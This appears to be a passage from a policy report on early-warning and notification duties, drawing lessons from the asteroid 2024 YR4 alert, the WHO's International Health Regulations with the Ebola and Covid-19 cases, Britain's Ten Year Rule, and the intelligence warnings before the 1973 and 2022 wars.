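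The time left before an impact does not affect an object's level on the scale, but it does affect the accompanying advice. At level 3, for example, an encounter merits public officials' attention if it is less than a decade away. The scale's wording has also become calmer. Objects at levels 2 to 4 originally "merited concern", but in the revised version they merit attention by astronomers. The scale's creator, Richard Binzel, told Rayl (2005) that the calculations had not changed.

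### 2024 YR4, from discovery to the all-clear

A survey telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after the asteroid had passed Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon. The centres soon calculated about a 0.05% chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. By 31 December it was at level 1 on the Torino scale, a level that some asteroid reaches two or three times a year.

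The probability rose through January as the asteroid moved away and faded. On 27 January the three centres agreed that it had passed 1%, which put the asteroid at level 3. NASA notified other US agencies the next day. On 29 January IAWN sent its first formal warning outside an exercise, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025). It gave the chance of impact as 1.3% and estimated that the asteroid was 40 to 90 metres across and could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres from the impact site. The UN's space office passed the warning to member states on 30 January, three days after the probability crossed the threshold.

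At a meeting on 4 February, IAWN decided to issue another notice if the impact probability rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view around April.

The asteroid also appeared to meet the conditions for mission planning, but SMPAG decided to wait. ESA (2025) explained that the size and probability were both very close to the thresholds. SMPAG planned to look again by early May, or sooner if the risk rose significantly. Waiting would delay planning only slightly, and most of the useful observations would be in by then.

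Some engineers studied possible missions anyway. According to Borzych, they found that a spacecraft launched in December 2025 could in theory reach the asteroid in February 2027, but current technology did not allow such a fast response. A warning issued under a duty with a twelve-month horizon would therefore come much too late for a deflection mission, but would still leave time for an evacuation.

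The probability peaked on 18 February, when NASA's centre put it at 3.1%, ESA's at 2.8% and the other Italian centre at 2.3%. New observations from larger telescopes then brought it below 1% by 21 February, and on 24 February IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave it as 0.004%.

By then, astronomers had begun to consider whether the asteroid might hit the Moon on the same day in 2032. The estimated chance rose to 4.3% after the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid in May 2025. Telescopes on the ground would not see it again until 2028, but Webb found it in February 2026. Using those images, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues calculated in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) that it will pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800. They also ruled out any impact with Earth in the next hundred years.

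### Why the probability rose before it collapsed

Suppose the possible orbits cross a line a million kilometres long, with every point on it equally likely. Earth is about 12,750 kilometres wide and sits on the line, 150,000 kilometres from its midpoint. Ignoring gravity, the chance of an impact is about 1.3%. The asteroid's path stays the same throughout, but new observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres around the same midpoint. Earth is still on it and now takes up a larger share, so the chance rises to 3.2%. Once the line has shrunk to 200,000 kilometres, Earth is no longer on it and the chance is zero.

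The early figure of 1.3% was correct on the evidence available at the time. When astronomers shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres, Earth has a 40% chance of still being on it, and 40% of 3.2% is 1.3%. In the other 60% of cases the risk disappears at once and few people hear about it, so the asteroids that make the news are mostly those whose probability happened to rise first.

A correct impact probability already takes possible rises and falls into account, so a rise from 1% to 3% is no reason to expect a further rise, although people may expect one. If an asteroid has a 1.3% chance of impact, the chance that its impact probability will ever reach 20% is at most 6.5%, since otherwise 1.3% would have been too low.

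The lunar figures are a real example of the same arithmetic. Before Webb's observations in 2026, de Wit and colleagues had a best estimate of −269,000 kilometres for the asteroid's position along one axis near Earth, with a standard error of 23,000. The asteroid would hit the Moon if it passed between −260,500 and −257,870 kilometres. Assuming a bell curve, the chance of that was about 4%. If new data had cut the error to 10,000 kilometres without moving the estimate, the chance would have risen to about 6.5%. Instead, the observations moved the estimate to −280,610 kilometres and cut the error to 720, which ruled out a lunar impact.

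Nobody made a mistake in issuing the 2025 alert, even though no danger followed. Only Apophis and 2024 YR4 have reached level 3 or higher on the Torino scale in the past 25 years, and both turned out to be harmless. If each had a 3% chance of hitting Earth, there was a 94% chance that both would miss.

A much lower threshold would produce many more alarms. In a simulation reported in *The effect of parallax and cadence on asteroid impact probabilities* (2014), about 30% of objects that came close to Earth had an impact probability above one in a million at some point, but no object's probability exceeded 3%.

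### How agencies and the press handled the rise

ESA advised its European partners to give the known facts, avoid speculation and point out that a 1% chance of impact means a 99% chance of a miss. NASA said less at first because it expected the probability to fall. IAWN's warning listed the regions under the possible path, from the eastern Pacific to South Asia, but NASA chose not to publish a detailed map. An amateur posted a fairly accurate one online, and a newspaper then redrew it, wrongly adding several countries. Some smaller papers repeated the error.

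Reporters often asked why the probability kept changing. Richard Moissl, who heads ESA's planetary defence office, told CBS News that the danger had not really changed and that the probability would most likely fall to zero. Borzych judged most of the coverage accurate and the public messaging a success. His review drew on 36 interviews and about 900 emails, but NASA's planetary defence office commissioned it to examine work that the office itself had led, so its criticisms are more informative than its praise.

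The main criticism was that some specialists heard about the asteroid too late. The Goldstone radar in California could have measured it only until about 29 December, before NASA had confirmed that it was at level 1. A radar measurement might have prevented the scare, although the holidays made a quick response unlikely. Borzych recommended automatically alerting more observers when an asteroid reaches level 1, letting NASA staff publish basic facts without seeking approval each time, and adding staff to the planetary defence office. NASA tested an automatic alert in April 2025, when another asteroid briefly reached level 1.

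The centres' own review, *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025), suggested checking systematically for lunar impacts as well. IAWN decided in February 2026 that lunar impacts would not require formal alerts, though it might raise the level of notification if people were in danger. IAWN (2026) recorded a suggestion that an exercise at a 2027 conference use an impact probability above 10%, so that emergency services would have to take part.

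More practice may be useful, because two new observatories could together find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current surveys do. Experts Borzych consulted expected level 1 alerts anywhere from several times a year to once a month.

### What carries over to man-made risks

The asteroid system works partly because all observers measure the same thing, an object's position in the sky. An observatory in Chile and an amateur in Japan can both record it, and three centres can check one another's calculations. With man-made risks, a laboratory can test whether a microbe has a dangerous property, and an AI company can measure what its model can do, but there is no accepted way to calculate a yearly probability of catastrophe from either result.

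The asteroid's positions and impact probabilities were also already public online, so NASA could delay a press release but could not have kept the asteroid secret. Publishing the data did not make an impact more likely. Reports of man-made risks would often have to stay secret, so fewer outsiders could check them.

Reporting an asteroid doesn't threaten anyone's business, but companies and laboratories often have a reason to keep quiet about man-made risks, much like the auditors who risk losing a client. Unlike an asteroid, a man-made threat can also change in response to a warning, for example if a weapons programme moves its work somewhere harder to find.

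Thresholds set in advance are the easiest part of the asteroid system to copy. IAWN had adopted its 1% threshold eight years earlier, so nobody had to argue in January 2025 about whether a 1.3% chance of impact was high enough for an alert. For man-made risks, the threshold would usually have to be an observable event instead of a probability. Officials could still decide to wait after the threshold was crossed, as SMPAG did. That was reasonable for 2024 YR4, because new observations were certain to arrive within weeks and the possible impact was almost eight years away. With a man-made risk, waiting might bring no new evidence and use up much of the year's notice.

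## Disease outbreaks: the duty to notify under the International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations require almost every government to tell the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, about outbreaks that may become international emergencies. Unlike the asteroid thresholds, this duty is legally binding, and an observable event triggers it rather than a calculated probability. It has been in force since 2007, long enough for researchers to test how officials apply it.

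Governments agreed on the present version of the regulations in 2005, after the SARS outbreak of 2003. The previous version covered only three diseases, according to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, a 2006 account of the reform. The present version covers any unexpected or unusual health event, whatever its origin.

### The four questions

Each country has a "national focal point", an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. Officials decide whether an event needs reporting by following a flow chart in Annex 2 of the Regulations, which appears in its current form in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). For four diseases there is nothing to decide. A government must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by a wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype.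 For other events that might matter internationally, including Ebola, cholera and illnesses with no known cause, officials ask four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

The government must notify the WHO if the answer to at least two of the four questions is yes, which is true of eleven of the sixteen possible sets of answers. A yes is also easy to reach, because the guidance splits the four questions into eleven smaller ones, and a yes to any of these counts as a yes to the larger question it belongs to. For example, the answer to the fourth question is yes once foreign officials or international media have asked for more information about the event.

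National authorities must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours and must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, though the Regulations set no penalty for failing to notify. They must report any event that "may" constitute an emergency of international concern, which is a lower standard than the one for American managers, who need only disclose a "probable" failure.

Suppose that on Monday a hospital in a port city admits nine people with severe pneumonia. Two of them are nurses who had treated earlier patients, and tests for influenza and SARS are negative. The national health ministry learns of the cases at noon on Wednesday and has until noon on Friday to assess them. The impact counts as serious because health staff are ill, and the event is unusual because nobody knows the cause. Meeting these two criteria is enough to require notification, so the ministry must notify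 the WHO by noon on Saturday at the latest. It doesn't have to establish how easily the disease spreads, or even that it is infectious.

Suppose the tests had instead found legionnaires' disease, which people catch from contaminated water droplets, and inspectors had traced it to a local factory. Nine cases may be a lot for one city, so the first answer would still be yes. But the cause is familiar and the disease won't spread abroad, so the ministry wouldn't have to notify. If a foreign newspaper then asked about the outbreak, the fourth answer would become yes and the ministry would have to notify.

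### Unofficial reports

The WHO can take up reports from the press, doctors or anyone else without waiting for a government to notify it, and must then ask the government concerned to verify them. The government has 24 hours to reply and to supply whatever information it has. If the government turns down the WHO's offer of help, the WHO should share what it knows with other countries when the risk is large enough to justify it.

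In 2004 the WHO's office for the Western Pacific had only one trainee scanning the media for rumours of outbreaks every day, according to *Regional event-based surveillance in WHO's Western Pacific Region*. A year later, the WHO gained the power to demand that governments verify such reports. This gives governments less reason to hide an outbreak, since the WHO may hear of it anyway. But informants get weak protection. The WHO has to pass unofficial reports to governments, and may keep the source confidential only where this is "duly justified". A doctor in a country that punishes people for reporting outbreaks might therefore reasonably stay quiet.

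The WHO generally does not share official notifications with other countries until it has confirmed international spread or declared an emergency, or until there is evidence that local control will fail.

The WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", after hearing from the affected government and a committee of experts. The government cannot veto the decision. After declaring an emergency, the Director-General issues recommendations on matters such as travel and screening. These are not binding and lapse after three months unless extended.

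### The 2024 amendments

After Covid-19, governments proposed more than 300 changes to the Regulations and agreed in June 2024 on a much smaller set, which came into force on 19 September 2025. One of these changes requires officials to also apply the four questions to clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause, like the one in the port city.

The best-known change is a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The Director-General can declare one only if an event already qualifies as an ordinary international emergency and comes from a communicable disease. The disease must also meet, or be at high risk of meeting, each of three conditions: it is spreading widely across several countries, overwhelming their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. Finally, it must require a coordinated response from whole governments and societies.

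The new level may help to mobilise vaccines and money, but it does not improve early warning, because it cannot come before the existing alarm. Governments rejected a proposal for a lower level, an "early action alert", which would have covered events that were not yet emergencies but already called for WHO advice.

Eleven states had rejected the amendments by the time they took effect. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines needed their parliaments to approve new obligations first, and planned to withdraw their rejections afterwards. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States had political objections. Observador's *Estados Unidos rejeitam alterações adotadas pela OMS para combater pandemias* (2025) reports those of the American government, which had already decided to leave the WHO. It said the changes could interfere with its sovereign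 right to make health policy and did too little to protect the agency from political influence, especially China's. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that the WHO cannot impose lockdowns. A state that rejects the amendments is still bound by the earlier text, including its duty to notify.

A separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, is not yet in force. The WHO's member states adopted it in May 2025, but countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). Developing countries want a guarantee of receiving vaccines made from the samples they hand over. Richer countries want scientists to have anonymous access to the genetic data, which would make such a guarantee hard to enforce, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen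 Access and Benefit Sharing*. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration on pandemics with only three votes against (Cullinan, 2026), but the annex was still unfinished in mid-November. Negotiators aim to complete it by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

### Do officials apply the questions consistently?

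The main test took place between November 2009 and January 2010. In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues asked all 193 focal points they could contact to judge ten invented events, and 142 did. Seven international experts judged the same events, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if at least five experts gave it.

The experts thought five of the ten events needed reporting, and a median of 82% of focal points agreed. Agreement fell to 51% for the four events that the experts would not have reported. The experts could not decide on the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people. Officials also disagreed about how large a rise in dengue fever counts as serious, and whether a bacterium that resists every antibiotic is still "unexpected" when resistance has been growing for years.

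Nearly two-thirds of focal points broke the two-answer rule at least once. Most often, they seem to have answered yes twice and then decided not to report. This may have been sensible, since Haustein and colleagues calculated that following the rule strictly would have produced significantly more false alarms without catching significantly more of the events that should have been reported.

A second study, *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012), applied the rule strictly to 175 past events, such as the appearance of a new pathogen or of drug resistance. One investigator answered the four questions using only what people knew at the time. Three experts, who did not see those answers, then judged with hindsight whether each event had been of international concern.

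The rule caught 44 of the 46 events that warranted a report. It also flagged 80 of the 129 that did not, so just over a third of the reports were justified. Edelstein and colleagues consider the false alarms worth accepting while notifications are few, because missing an epidemic does far more harm than sending an unnecessary email. They also note that, in practice, officials would discard the least worrying events before applying the questions, which would raise the share of justified reports.

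About a quarter of the events in the sample were of international concern. If only one in fifty had been, about 3% of the reports would have been justified at the same error rates.

Most of the false alarms came from the vaguer questions. The investigator's answers matched the experts' later view half the time on seriousness, 58% of the time on unusualness, 81% on international spread, and 96% on travel and trade restrictions. The last figure may partly reflect how few outbreaks lead to restrictions. Drafters could reduce false alarms by defining "serious" and "unusual" more tightly, but the definitions might then exclude a threat that nobody had imagined.

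Both studies measured what officials would report if they faced no other obstacles. In *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, Anema, Druyts and colleagues surveyed 133 focal points during the same winter. They found that 89% thought the 24-hour deadline reasonable, but 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify. Britain's focal point, for instance, seeks the health department's approval before reporting even a confirmed case of a disease on the mandatory list, according to the *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*. Ten years later, some of the 121 focal points that answered *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* still had trouble getting information or cooperation from other ministries.

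It is hard to check how well any country complies. *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023* (Talwar and Kirk, 2026) covers the records of 951 events. The records did not show which events Australia had passed to the WHO, or why, and did not consistently give the date when an event began. Australia is a rich country with a well-run health system, so if it cannot reconstruct its own decisions, the WHO has little chance of auditing those of nearly 200 states.

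### Ebola in 2014

The West African Ebola epidemic began in a village in Guinea, where a small boy died in December 2013. In late January a local health worker told district officials about five sudden deaths from severe diarrhoea, and investigators suspected cholera. Guinea's health ministry issued an alert about an unidentified illness in mid-March. Within about ten days a laboratory in France had identified Ebola, and on 23 March the WHO announced 49 cases and 29 deaths.

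Guinea therefore reported the outbreak quickly once it had identified Ebola. The first long delay, of about three months, came from weak clinics and laboratories. A duty to notify could not have prevented it, because nobody in authority knew there was an Ebola outbreak to report.

The second delay was the WHO's. The disease reached Liberia by the end of March and Sierra Leone by May, and in June the charity Médecins Sans Frontières said it was out of control. The Director-General declared an international emergency on 8 August, 138 days after the first announcement. More than 900 people had died by then, and the total eventually passed 11,000.

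A panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, reviewed the response for the WHO in 2015 and called the delay unjustifiable. The panel could not establish why the warnings of May and June had failed to produce an adequate response, but it found that the WHO was reluctant to confront governments and that governments feared for their trade. It recommended an intermediate level of alarm so that the WHO could call for help before an outbreak met the full definition of an emergency. Governments rejected a similar early alert in 2024.

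### Covid-19 in 2019 and 2020

In late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan, China, noticed patients with unexplained pneumonia. On 30 December the city's health authority sent hospitals two urgent notices, which soon leaked online. The WHO learned of the cluster the next day from the authority's website and other public sources; China had not formally notified it. The WHO asked for verification on 1 January and received details of 44 patients on 3 January, although the Regulations allow only 24 hours for a reply.

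Severe pneumonia of unknown cause would seem to require a yes to the first two questions in Annex 2, as it did in the invented port city. WHO's power to use unofficial reports made up for the missing notification, but only after a delay of days. The delay in confirming how the disease spread was more damaging. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January, but Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that people were infecting one another until 20 January.

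The WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency. Wuhan went into lockdown on the second day of the meeting. The Director-General declared an emergency on 30 January, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China.

An independent panel that the WHO set up under Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, reported in May 2021 that the Director-General could have declared COVID-19 an emergency on 22 January 2020. The panel was more critical of the weeks that followed, because most governments waited through February to see whether the disease would reach them. Many acted only after the WHO began calling it a pandemic on 11 March, a word that had no legal force under the Regulations. The panel wanted the WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks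 without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice.

An extra week of warning might have saved many lives in a fast-growing epidemic. But the formal declaration did not trigger any pre-agreed response, and governments let more than five weeks pass after it, so most of them would probably not have used an extra week.

### The price of reporting

A country that reports an outbreak may lose trade and visitors within days. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* describes how Mexico and the United States notified the WHO of a new influenza virus in 2009. Several countries then suspended flights to Mexico, and some banned North American pork, which does not transmit the virus. During the Ebola epidemic, almost a quarter of the WHO's members imposed travel bans or other measures that the agency had not recommended, according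 to the Stocking panel. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, Britain and other countries stopped flights from southern Africa almost at once. South Africa's government complained that it was being punished for good science.

The focal point officials whom Anema and colleagues interviewed worried that early contact with the WHO or neighbouring countries would cause needless alarm, excessive media attention and unnecessary restrictions.

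National and global interests can conflict sharply. Suppose that reporting an outbreak would cost a country $200 million in lost trade and tourism. The outbreak has a one in ten chance of becoming an epidemic, in which case an early report would save the country $1 billion and the rest of the world $20 billion. On average, reporting saves the country only $100 million, so its finance minister might well argue against it. Yet reporting would leave the world as a whole, including that country, $1.9 billion better off on average.

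A fund that repaid the country more than $100 million would change the minister's advice. The Stocking panel suggested something similar, insurance for countries that suffer economically after notifying. The loss caused by notifying is hard to measure, because tourists also stay away from an outbreak that nobody has formally reported.

The panel also proposed penalties for countries whose restrictions go beyond the WHO's advice. Under the Regulations, such a country must already explain its health reasons, but the WHO cannot make it reopen its border. Governments considered tighter limits during the 2024 negotiations but agreed only that the Director-General could help the countries involved talk to each other. Many would probably resist anything stronger, since travel bans are popular with voters and occasionally justified, as in New Zealand, where a closed border kept Covid-19 deaths low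 for two years.

The Regulations keep the first report of an outbreak partly confidential. This gives the WHO and the affected government a little time before restrictions begin, but it also leaves other countries unaware of the outbreak while travellers may already be carrying the disease.

### An event has to come first

The Regulations define an event as a case of disease or "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". The second part is broad enough to include a laboratory leak before anyone falls ill, and under the guidance to Annex 2, an event can be serious without any human cases. But the duty to notify applies only after something has happened, so a notification gives early warning only to countries other than the one where the outbreak starts, usually by days or weeks.

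The regulations do not require officials to look for risks a year ahead. Research that might produce a dangerous organism next year, such as the work towards mirror bacteria that some biologists fear, would not normally count as an event while it stayed safely in the laboratory. Only governments have a duty to notify the WHO, and whether a laboratory director must tell her own government depends on national law. Even if she does, the news might not reach the country's focal point, since only 17% of the focal points in the survey by Anema and colleagues received surveillance data from national security agencies.

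The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement may go slightly further. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a draft that would cover any pathogen with the potential to spread steadily among people and cause a pandemic emergency. A government might then have to share a virus found in a bat before it had infected anyone. In September, negotiators were still debating what a country must do after detecting such a pathogen, and a duty that begins with detection would not cover pathogens that do not yet exist.

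## War: the Ten Year Rule, lists of indicators, and the warnings of 1973 and 2022

Governments need not notify the WHO until something has happened. People who warn of war have to judge what an enemy will do before it attacks, which is closer to what a one-year duty would require. From 1919 to 1932, British ministers instead told the armed forces how many years of peace to assume.

### The Ten Year Rule

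In August 1919 the Cabinet told the army, navy and air force to draw up their budgets on the assumption that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years. Ministers wanted to help the Treasury balance its books. In March 1923 the prime minister confirmed, in answer to a member of Parliament, that the instruction still applied (Hansard, 1923). The ten years originally ran from 1919, so on a strict reading the forces could by then assume only six more years without a great war, and one fewer each year after that.

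In 1928 Winston Churchill, who ran the Treasury, removed the Ten Year Rule's end date. He proposed that the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the Cabinet on strategy, decide what the forces should assume. The British Cabinet's *The Basis of Service Estimates* records the committee's recommendation to assume that "at any given date" there would be no major war for ten years. The ten years then restarted every day until ministers cancelled the rule. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, objected that it would be most dangerous to be nine and a half years away from readiness.

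The committee recommended two safeguards. It would review the assumption each year before the forces drew up their budgets, and its secretary would have to remind the prime minister when the review was due. Asking for a review at any other time would be "the duty of any Department" that thought events had made the assumption doubtful.

The second safeguard was a kind of early warning duty. It specified who had to speak up and who had to listen, and doubt was enough to require a report. But it set no deadline and no observable trigger, so a department had to decide for itself that the world had changed. The armed forces were the most likely to do so, but they stood to gain money from an alarm, so the Treasury could discount their fears. The Foreign Office had less to gain, but it did not always want to raise the alarm. In 1931 the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, wanted to drop the rule,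 but his foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, succeeded in keeping it.

Japan attacked Manchuria that September and Shanghai the following January. The heads of the armed forces protested again, and on 23 March 1932 the Cabinet abandoned the rule. It added that this did not justify raising defence spending without regard to the economic crisis, and little happened for some time. The committee that was to plan the repair of Britain's worst military weaknesses first met twenty months later, in November 1933, according to The National Archives' *Extract from a review dated 1935 covering defence policy, 1923-1935* (1935). In February 1934 the air minister told colleagues that he was "gravely perturbed" by other countries' progress, yet he proposed only two new squadrons for home defence, partly because disarmament talks were continuing. Defence spending later rose from £113.9 million in 1934–35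 to £382.5 million in 1938–39, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*.

### How much harm the rule did

Defence spending fell from £766 million in 1919–20 to £102 million in 1932. Almost nine-tenths of that fall had happened by 1921–22, as Britain wound down its wartime forces, though critics long blamed the rule. The historian John Ferris showed in the 1980s that the rule had little effect on the forces before 1924 and became a real instrument of Treasury control only in the years after that. *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule* (Bell, 2010) argues that its impact was modest even then. Ferris also found that Britain spent more on defence in the 1920s than any other country, a finding that Prospect's *Myths of appeasement* uses to argue that Britain never really disarmed.

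The military chiefs took a different view at the time. In April 1931 the head of the navy, Sir Frederick Field, reported that the fleet could no longer protect British trade effectively in a war, and he blamed both the rule and the pressure to economise. He had a budget to defend, so his report isn't neutral evidence. The revisionists seem right about most of the 1920s, but the case against the rule is stronger for its last years.

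Britain went to war in September 1939, so the assumption of ten years' peace was correct until September 1929 and false after that. Nobody could have noticed the change at the time. Hitler's party then had 12 seats in the German parliament, and a department that reported he would cause a war in 1939 would have been guessing.

A twelve-month duty would have required much less foresight, since nobody would have had to report the coming war until the autumn of 1938. By then it would have been too late to start rearming, because training crews and building airfields took years. Rearmament, like a mission to deflect an asteroid, had to begin earlier, on weaker evidence.

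### Watching for the steps an enemy must take

After the Second World War, American intelligence agencies developed indications and warning, a method for shorter time horizons. Cynthia Grabo, an analyst who practised it for much of the Cold War, described it in a classified handbook in 1972. A shortened version was later published as *Anticipating Surprise*.

Analysts first list the steps an enemy would have to take, or would probably take, before attacking. They draw on its military doctrine, its past campaigns and its logistical needs, such as fuel, ammunition, bridges and hospitals. Each step becomes an indicator, and the analysts arrange for somebody to watch for it with satellites, intercepted messages or informants. They also record what is normal, since a call-up of reservists means little in a month when the enemy always holds one. Finally, they judge whether preparation for war explains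 the whole pattern better than anything else.

Some indicators are much more informative than others. Suppose officials put the chance of an attack this year at 5%. If troops gather at the border before 90% of attacks, but also in 30% of years without one, seeing them gather raises the chance to about 14%. If blood supplies reach field hospitals before 60% of attacks, but in only 2% of years without one, seeing that as well raises the chance to about 83%.

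This calculation assumes that the two signs are independent. If one very realistic exercise would produce both, the blood adds much less evidence. Grabo did not think counting indicators could settle whether an enemy would attack. An enemy can skip steps on the list, or take nearly all of them without having decided to fight. She saw a warning as a judgement about the enemy's intentions, and thought it useless until it reached somebody who could act on it.

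Grabo described several weaknesses in the method. Many preparations are ambiguous, because an army that fears an attack moves troops and calls up reserves much as an attacker does. Analysts seldom look for deception, which can be as simple as announcing an exercise. She also thought analysts were much better at judging whether an attack was likely than at predicting its date, because attackers often postpone.

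Postponed attacks cause alarm fatigue, the tendency to stop believing warnings after several have come to nothing. In the winter of 1939–40, Gijsbertus Sas, a Dutch military attaché in Berlin, repeatedly sent home the date of Germany's planned invasion, which a German officer had given him. The dates were accurate when he sent them, but Hitler kept postponing the attack, so the reports looked like false alarms and Sas's superiors lost faith in him. When he reported the correct date in May 1940, some of them doubted him.

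### Israel in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973. Most of Israel's soldiers were reservists who were still at home, and fewer than 500 soldiers held the forts along the Suez Canal. More than 2,600 Israelis died in the war. A commission led by Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court, investigated the failure and published its first findings in April 1974.

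It concluded that military intelligence had plenty of warning signs. In late September, King Hussein of Jordan told the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian forces were in position for war. Egypt began a large exercise beside the canal on 1 October. On 4 October the families of Soviet advisers started leaving Egypt and Syria, and photographs from a reconnaissance flight that day showed an unprecedented build-up along the canal. On 5 October military intelligence listed many of the signs in a report and conceded that they looked like preparations to attack, but concluded that the probability of war was low.

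The Agranat Commission blamed this on a theory that Israelis came to call "the conception". According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike Israel's air bases, and Syria would not fight without Egypt. The theory rested on good intelligence about Egyptian thinking. But late in 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided not to wait for the aircraft. He planned a limited advance across the canal, protected by anti-aircraft missiles. The analysts went on treating the missing aircraft as proof that Egypt wasn't ready and explained the other signs as an exercise.

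In effect, they had made one indicator a condition for all the others. Any warning duty with a narrow trigger carries this risk. If a law required a report only once somebody had a particular piece of equipment, for example, a danger that no longer depended on that equipment could go unreported. The drafters would have to review the trigger whenever the reasoning behind it changed.

Alarm fatigue also played a part. In the spring of 1973, similar signs had led the chief of staff, David Elazar, to raise the army's readiness at considerable cost. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had thought war unlikely. When no attack came, he seemed to have been right, so colleagues had more reason to trust his judgement in October.

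At least one analyst, Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the southern command, read the signs correctly. He wrote on 1 and 3 October that the exercise might be cover for a real attack, but his superior did not send the papers on to headquarters. Zeira had promised the army at least 48 hours' notice, enough to call up the reserves, and the army had planned around that. The commission found that he had no basis for the promise. A firm warning came from a senior Egyptian source only in the early hours of 6 October, about ten hours before the attack, and it gave the wrong time of day.

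The commission recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and several other officers. It also wanted stronger research staffs outside military intelligence, so that no single agency could settle the question. Military intelligence later set up its own unit to argue against prevailing views. Rival analysts would probably have helped in 1973, but having several agencies also lets a government choose the answer it likes best.

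### Ukraine in 2021 and 2022

Russia massed more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, withdrew some of them, and began a second build-up in the autumn. By October, satellite images, intercepted messages and other secret sources had led American officials to conclude that President Vladimir Putin was planning a full-scale invasion. President Joe Biden sent the director of the CIA to Moscow in early November to warn Putin against invading, and American and British officials briefed their allies.

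They also published much more than intelligence agencies normally do. In December, American officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops as early as the start of 2022. In January, the British government named a politician it believed Moscow was considering as a future leader in Kyiv. Late that month, Reuters reported that Russia had moved blood supplies close to the border. Russia invaded on 24 February, more than four months after the first American briefings.

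Many governments had not believed that Russia would invade Ukraine. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* afterwards that French analysts had seen the build-up but thought that conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much, so they expected Putin to choose another option. They were right about the cost, but Putin attacked anyway. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

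The doubters had some good reasons. American and British agencies had been wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003, and they could not show allies all their evidence without exposing sources. Russia had also pulled some troops back the previous spring, and its officials kept denying any plan to invade. The agencies foresaw the attack but misjudged its outcome, and many American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days.

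Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had another reason to play the warnings down. In January he complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy. He later told *The Washington Post* that a public warning to Ukrainians would have cost the country $7 billion a month from October. That would have come to more than $30 billion by the invasion, or roughly a sixth of Ukraine's yearly output. His estimate is hard to check, and he had his own decisions to defend. Some preparations would have been much cheaper and could have stayed secret. Ukraine moved aircraft and air defences shortly before the attack, but it ordered general mobilisation only on the day of the invasion. Russia took Kherson, a regional capital in the south, within about a week, and Zelensky's critics argue that earlier preparations might have saved more of the region.

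### Failing to detect and failing to persuade

A warning system can fail at detection, when the people responsible for warning never reach the right conclusion, even if they have the evidence. It can also fail at persuasion, when they warn in time but the recipients don't believe them or don't act. Israel failed mainly at detection in 1973. In the 2022 case, the Americans and British detected the danger months ahead but failed to persuade many of their allies.

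The two failures can overlap. Siman-Tov detected the danger but could not get his warning past his superior. The distinction still matters for a reporting duty because the remedies differ. Better sources, competing analysts and regular reviews of old assumptions help with detection. They would have done little to help Ukraine's economy or make French officials trust the Americans. Recipients are easier to persuade when they have seen the evidence directly or when past warnings from the same source proved accurate. Agreeing on a response in advance reduces the need for persuasion, at least for cheap measures such as dispersing aircraft or checking stocks.

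Requiring Siman-Tov's superior to pass on the reports might have helped Israel in 1973, if someone higher up had been willing to question the conception. Requiring the United States to warn its allies would have changed little in 2022, because it warned them anyway.

### What American law requires

A law passed in December 2020 requires the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the American intelligence agencies, to send Congress an assessment of worldwide threats every year. The 2026 edition came out on 18 March. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, that edition treated AI as a central driver of power and strategic risk and judged that China aims to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. If a danger emerges in April, Congress may not learn of it until the next edition eleven months later, unless officials choose to report it sooner.

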